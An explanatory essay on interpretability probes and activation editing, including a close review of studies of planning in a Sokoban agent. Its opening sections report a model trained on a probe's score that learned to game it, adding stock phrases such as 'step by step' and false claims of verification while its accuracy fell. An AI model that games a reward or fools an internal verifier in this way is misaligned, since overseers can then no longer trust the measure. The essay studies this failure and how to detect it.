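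Suppose an agent lays out all its correct answers neatly and all its wrong ones messily. A probe that detects only neatness, scoring neat answers 0.9 and messy ones 0.1, separates right from wrong perfectly. If half the answers are correct, the average score is 0.5. Training the agent to increase this score teaches it to write every answer neatly, which raises the average to 0.9 even if it gets no more answers right. The training also doesn't penalize the agent for getting more answers wrong, as long as they are neat.

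Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) observed this in Qwen2.5-0.5B in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The model had to combine three or four numbers into a sum that reaches a target. After ordinary training with an automatic answer checker, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether its answer would be correct. The students then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward, while still recording the true accuracy.

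| Updates | Average probe score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

A second run started from a model that had not yet been trained with the checker. Its probe score also reached 0.99, while its accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Training a model to raise a probe's score can therefore stop the score from tracking what it measured before. By the end, every response contained at least three of seven stock features, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. When the checker supplied the reward, only 15% of responses did. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model once answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

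The same probe was useful when it did not supply the reward. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% without changing the model. The students also tried two limited uses in training. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could never earn much. In the other, they trained only on the four responses out of eight that the probe scored highest, with the checker still supplying the reward. Accuracy did not collapse in either case, and its small gains were not statistically significant when the students counted one response per problem. But selecting responses with the probe still changed the model's behaviour, halving the average number of answers it gave per response from 1.83 to 0.91.

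Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training with the probe as a reward led the model to use the probe's direction. Before this training, edits along that direction had about the same effect on accuracy as random edits. Afterwards, at one edit strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. This is weak evidence. Accuracy without any edit was 23.7%, so most of the gap came from the random edit lowering accuracy. With about 100 problems, a difference of 8 points could also be due to chance, and at twice the strength the random direction did better.

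Training on a probe's score has also worked. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct false claims in its own long answers. One set of probes marked claims that were probably false. Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each one, and another set of probes scored the result. The reward was that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, as measured by a separate model with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800. Using the separate model instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

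The trained model alone accounts for only 10 of those 58 points. Another 13 came from claims that it corrected or retracted, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from text in the context. The inserted corrections also reduced the average number of claims per answer from 63.6 to 59.1.

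During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. The Stanford students instead replaced the copy with the latest model every round. This difference can't fully explain the opposite outcomes, because stock phrases could also fool a probe on a frozen model. Prasad and colleagues also had the additional ratings, a much larger model and probes trained to judge corrections. They acknowledge that further training might still teach a model to evade the probe.

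Several of their checks would suit any study of this kind. With no corrections inserted, the trained model made as many claims as the original, so it had not become more accurate simply by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed similar. In a blind comparison, another model chose its answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. The reward probes also selected corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's.

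The most important check is a measure of the real target that is never used in training. Prasad and colleagues had a measure that was only partly independent, because the model that judged the final answers had also labelled the probes' training data, so they checked many of its judgements by hand. When researchers can't independently measure every output, they can periodically label a new sample and test the old probe on it. If the score keeps rising while the probe's accuracy on new samples falls, that is a reason to stop training.

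### Live edits and altered tests

Researchers edit activations to test whether an agent uses them, but the effects of an edit can outlast the test. A recurrent agent carries the edit forward in its memory. If 90% of the change survives each step, 12% remains after 20 steps. By then the agent may also have moved somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Steps after an edit should not go into a dataset of ordinary behaviour, and it is best to make the edit in a copy of the episode and then discard the copy. As a check on the editing code, an edit of size zero should leave every action unchanged.

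An edited agent may also behave unlike any unedited agent. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by comparing edited models with unedited ones in the real situation that the edit was meant to imitate. In a game with two choices per round, they pushed a model's activations towards a particular opponent's strategy. The model's choices moved closer to those it makes against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss-20B in a poker game, this happened in about 50% of trials, so the edit did not reproduce the effect of actually facing a stronger hand.

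Even without edits, a test can change what the agent does by changing its task. Researchers may simplify the prompt, forbid written reasoning or make the agent wait, as in the Sokoban study in the next section. Sobotka and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, which makes the moment before the action easy to locate but may suppress reasoning they would otherwise write. The findings held when the researchers repeated their main tests with the abstract game presented as a financial decision and a word game presented as a search for a corporate spy.

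Researchers can check an altered test by running the agent in the ordinary and altered versions and comparing its success rate and actions. They can also fit the probe in one version and score it in the other. If the score drops sharply, the probe may be detecting something that exists only under test conditions.

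## A full study examined: planning in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent trained only by reward had learned to plan. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them to guide what the agent does. They tested for this by probing the agent's activations, tracking how the decoded plans changed over time, comparing training checkpoints, and editing the activations.

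### Sokoban and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in this study have 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. Its memory has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, together with a summary of the whole board. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of unseen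 levels.

### Two questions about every square

Because the memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would be stored square by square. For each square, they chose two target variables, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can also be "never". The table shows the labels for a made-up corridor in which the agent pushes a box two squares to the right.

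| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents at the start | agent | box | empty | target |
| Agent next enters from | never | left | left | never |
| Box next pushed off to | never | right | right | never |
| Contents after one push | empty | agent | box | target |
| Agent next enters from | never | never | left | never |
| Box next pushed off to | never | never | right | never |

The labels record what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. If the agent later made a mistake, the labels for earlier steps include that mistake. This avoids a problem with the decoded grid maps in the previous sections, where the labels described the true world regardless of what the agent believed.

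The smaller probe is linear and uses only the 32 activations for the square being predicted. With five possible answers, it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The larger one uses a 3 × 3 patch and has 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels, so no level should appear in both training and testing. As a baseline, they fitted probes of the same shape to the raw board. The table gives macro F1, the average of the scores for each answer in the paper's appendix.

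| Input to the probe | Agent: one square | Agent: 3 × 3 | Box: one square | Box: 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Widening a probe's input from one square to nine helps the raw-board probe far more than it helps the probes on the agent's memory. The same is true of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 probes. The agent therefore seems to store most of what it has computed about a square at that square.

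### What else could produce the scores

The trained agent always takes the move it scores highest, and Sokoban has no randomness, so the board and the agent's memory determine the rest of the episode even if the agent never looks ahead. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore predict the whole route by simulating the agent, but a probe with 160 weights that reads a single square cannot. The network must have already brought the information to that square in a simple form.

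That information might still not be a plan. The network could store the best direction to push a box from every square, whether or not the agent will ever bring one there. A probe that read these directions would predict the pushes along the agent's route, but it would also predict pushes from squares that no box will leave. The published scores imply that roughly 90% of squares have the label "never" for boxes, so the probe would have made many false predictions. Instead, when the one-square probe on layer 2 predicted a push in some direction, it was right 91% to 93% of the time.

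The raw-board baseline is weak. The one-square version uses only the contents of that square and predicts "never" almost everywhere. It predicts "right" for about two squares per board, presumably those with a box that is not yet on a target, and 27% of these predictions are correct. Even the 7 × 7 version can only compute weighted sums, whereas the agent passes the board through nine rounds of nonlinear computation before each move. Beating this baseline shows that the agent's computation makes its future route much easier to read, but not that training was necessary for this.

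Probing an untrained copy of the network would test that, but Bush and colleagues do not report doing so. They did probe the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and the scores rose steeply early on. Those scores help but are not an equivalent comparison, because each checkpoint's labels came from its own play, and the future of an agent that moves almost at random is hard to predict from any activations. An untrained copy would probably score far below the trained agent, since random weights are unlikely to compute routes around walls, but the test would take little work.

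The researchers also tried describing a plan as a list of the agent's actions from one to ten steps ahead. Probes that read a whole layer, with 10,240 weights, predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. Someone who had started with this description of a plan might have concluded that the agent does not plan.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they decoded the agent's plan and compared it with what the agent later did. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

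They describe this as the plan getting better, but the score only measures agreement with later behaviour, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad route. In almost any process that ends in a decision, the decision becomes easier to predict as it approaches, whether or not the process involves search.

A more specific test used hand-made corridors. Each corridor had a box and a target at the far end and another target at the entrance, with a second box beside the entrance target and the agent next to that box. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target looks attractive but permanently blocks the corridor. If the agent plans backwards from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did.

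| Corridor length | Waiting steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Extra ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

The delay is probably more than the time information takes to travel across the board. Any network that passes information between neighbouring squares should show some delay, but information can cross nine squares in one step of this network, one for each layer in each tick, and the agent needed an extra step for every four squares.

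Forcing the agent to wait changes its task, but agents of this kind also delay without being forced to. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports similar probes on another DRC agent and links the benefit of thinking time to the agent's habit of pacing before it acts. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) add that this agent's plan changes faster during such pauses.

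The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is thinner. Bush and colleagues show decoded routes that grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and routes that disappear when they turn out to be impossible. These examples come mostly from levels designed to be easy to read. The researchers give five examples of each pattern and don't report how often it fails to appear. The decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples where they added a wall across the planned route, but in only three of the five where they removed a wall to open a shorter one.

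One set of examples is relevant to the worry about labels. The researchers showed the network boards with boxes and targets but no agent, so there was no future behaviour to predict. The probes still decoded connected routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels the routes later faded, and the researchers could not explain why.

### A correlation over training

If thinking time helps the agent because of the decoded plans, the plans and the benefit should emerge together during training. For each of the 50 checkpoints, Bush and colleagues counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before acting. They found a strong positive correlation between a checkpoint's probe score and its gain from waiting.

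This is the weakest part of the study. Most things that improve during training correlate with one another, and 50 checkpoints from a single run are not 50 independent observations. An agent that can barely play also has little to gain from waiting, whether or not its activations encode plans. The evidence would be more convincing if, across several training runs, the benefit of waiting appeared late whenever the plans did.

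The paper's appendix also shows that readable plans do not guarantee a large benefit from extra time. A probe could read plans well in a smaller agent with one layer and nine ticks per step, but waiting five steps let that agent solve only an additional 0.8% of medium levels. An agent with nine layers and one tick solved an additional 5.3%. The smaller agent may have had less use for waiting because it already computes for nine ticks before every move.

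### Steering the agent onto the longer route

The researchers then edited the agent's memory by adding the probe's 32 weights for the desired answer to a square's activations. They built 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. At every step, the researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or box had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random weights of similar size. The figures are percentages with standard deviations over five probes.

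| Edited layer | Agent path: probe weights | Agent path: random weights | Box route: probe weights | Box route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe's weights did better in every row, but the random results varied widely. For agent paths in layer 3, a standard deviation of 37.9 around an average of 27.8% is possible only if at least one of the five random edits worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. With five random draws, the randomisation test described earlier cannot give a *p*-value below 1/6. A hundred draws would have shown how unusual the probe's weights are.

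The level design helps explain why random edits work at all. Each level has two routes, and the edit marks every square of one of them. Anything that disrupts the agent's memory of those squares may leave the other route as the best remaining option. Consistent with this, when the researchers left out the "never" edits and only marked the start of the long path, success fell sharply on agent paths but much less on box routes. The box results are therefore better evidence that the agent follows the encoded direction, even though the percentages are lower. Layer 3 has the clearest contrast with random edits.

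Bush and colleagues do not report the harder comparison with other probe directions, such as adding "left" where the edit calls for "never". They do report a test in which the edit has to improve the agent's performance. They used 200 levels like the blocked corridors above, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Adding the weights for entering the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, enabled it to solve levels it would otherwise fail. This result is valuable because damaging an agent rarely improves its performance. Damage could help here, however, if it made the agent hesitate and so gave it more time to think, which is why this test also needs the random edits. In layer 2, the edit for the agent's path worked well, but the edit for the box did no better than random weights.

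After an edit in the two-route levels, the researchers decoded the agent's plan again and found the long route in it. They had edited only the first square of that route, so the arrows on the rest of it came from the network. The edited squares don't count as evidence, because a probe will detect its own weights there.

### Other agents and another game

Apart from the comparison of thinking time, the results so far come from one trained agent. Bush and colleagues also studied, more briefly, the one-layer and nine-layer agents and a ResNet, a network without memory that passes the board through 24 blocks. In all three, probes predicted the two variables far better from the agent's activations than from the raw board, and edits using the probes' weights steered the agent more often than edits using random weights. The main result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one agent's weights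 or to require a recurrent network.

However, the probes' accuracy only loosely matched how well edits worked. In the nine-layer agent, edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, where the probes were slightly more accurate. In the ResNet, edits worked very well in the first block, although the probes did better in later ones. For both networks, the researchers also multiplied the probe's weights by four after finding that this was necessary.

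All these agents keep the shape of the board in their activations, which suits a game played on a grid. Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, also uses a grid but has no fixed route to the end. The researchers first looked for the variable that had captured the agent's path in Sokoban and found little sign of it. "After experimentation", they found that probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They call these results very preliminary and report no edits to the agent's activations. Since they do not say how many variables they tried, the 16-step result needs testing on new episodes, preferably with a newly trained agent.

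### The same plans in single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues later examined the weights of a DRC agent directly. Their network was trained separately, for two billion steps, and took coloured pixels as input. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies, so the two teams were not fully independent. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so there are 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and found that they could interpret many without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square has a high value if the agent will later push a box to the right from there.

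The researchers counted 59 channels as carrying the plan. To test this, they erased each channel's value from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. The channels could still help with the current move but could not carry information forward from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

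They also compared editing channels with editing along probe directions. They measured how often each kind of edit made the agent switch to a different move that they had chosen, using 10,000 moments from ordinary levels rather than hand-made ones.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move | 98.9 to 99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
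| Box probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Agent probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

They conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures support this for the agent's own movements. But for boxes, the probe did almost as well as the channels, so it evidently captured much of what the agent uses. The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, since those channels feed the output almost directly.

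The weights also show how the plan forms. Some connections start a path at each box and each target. Others copy a path's activation to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and weaker connections let the path turn. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. This agrees with the two-way search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded pictures.

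An explanation at this level allows predictions that a probe score does not. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy kept 90% of the activation. A path would then fall to 35% of its strength after 10 squares and 4% after 30. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans did fade out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve one 40 × 40 level that it had failed. Multiplying them by 1.4 made the plan on such a level get stuck in a loop.

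The same work gives firmer evidence on evaluation. The researchers found moments in 512 levels where part of a plan had collapsed next to a square with a negative value, and they made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next ten or so moves. The network therefore discards routes because they run into obstacles.

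The agent doesn't seem to compare route lengths, though. In one level, the researchers started the network with two nearly finished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. Its usual preference for short routes is a by-product of their connecting sooner. The agent does reject plans that cannot work, but whether it evaluates consequences depends on how strictly one defines "evaluate".

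Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, had similar channels and connections. However, an automatic method labelled their channels, and it agreed only moderately with the manual labels on the first network (F1 73.7%). Some behaviour remains unexplained, such as how the agent decides to switch from one box to another.

### AI researchers given the same question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) describes an experiment in which language models investigated the same question. In their system, Station, six models propose experiments, run them and publish the results to one another. The models received the game, a trained agent and the question of whether such agents form internal plans, but they had neither the original paper nor web access. Du and Chung had divided the original paper's findings into 11 items and counted how many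 appeared in Station's final reports with supporting evidence.

Over three runs, Station recovered 75.8% of the items on average. It found nearly all of those about probing (99.1%), but fewer about how plans form and change (63.9%) and about edits (60.5%). It missed the agent's bidirectional search. A language model did the scoring. One of the original study's authors checked six reports without knowing their source and agreed with 64 of the model's 66 judgements.

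This shows that the main findings can be reproduced without following the original instructions, although Du and Chung acknowledge that some of the models may have seen the original paper in training. It adds less evidence that such agents plan, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers and the models studied an agent supplied to them rather than training new ones. The scoring also gave credit only for agreement with the original study, so a well-supported objection would have earned none.

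Four other set-ups, based on two existing AI research systems, recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the items and almost nothing beyond the probing results. According to Du and Chung, records from these set-ups suggest that the systems chose unsuitable target variables early on, which limited their later work on plans and edits.
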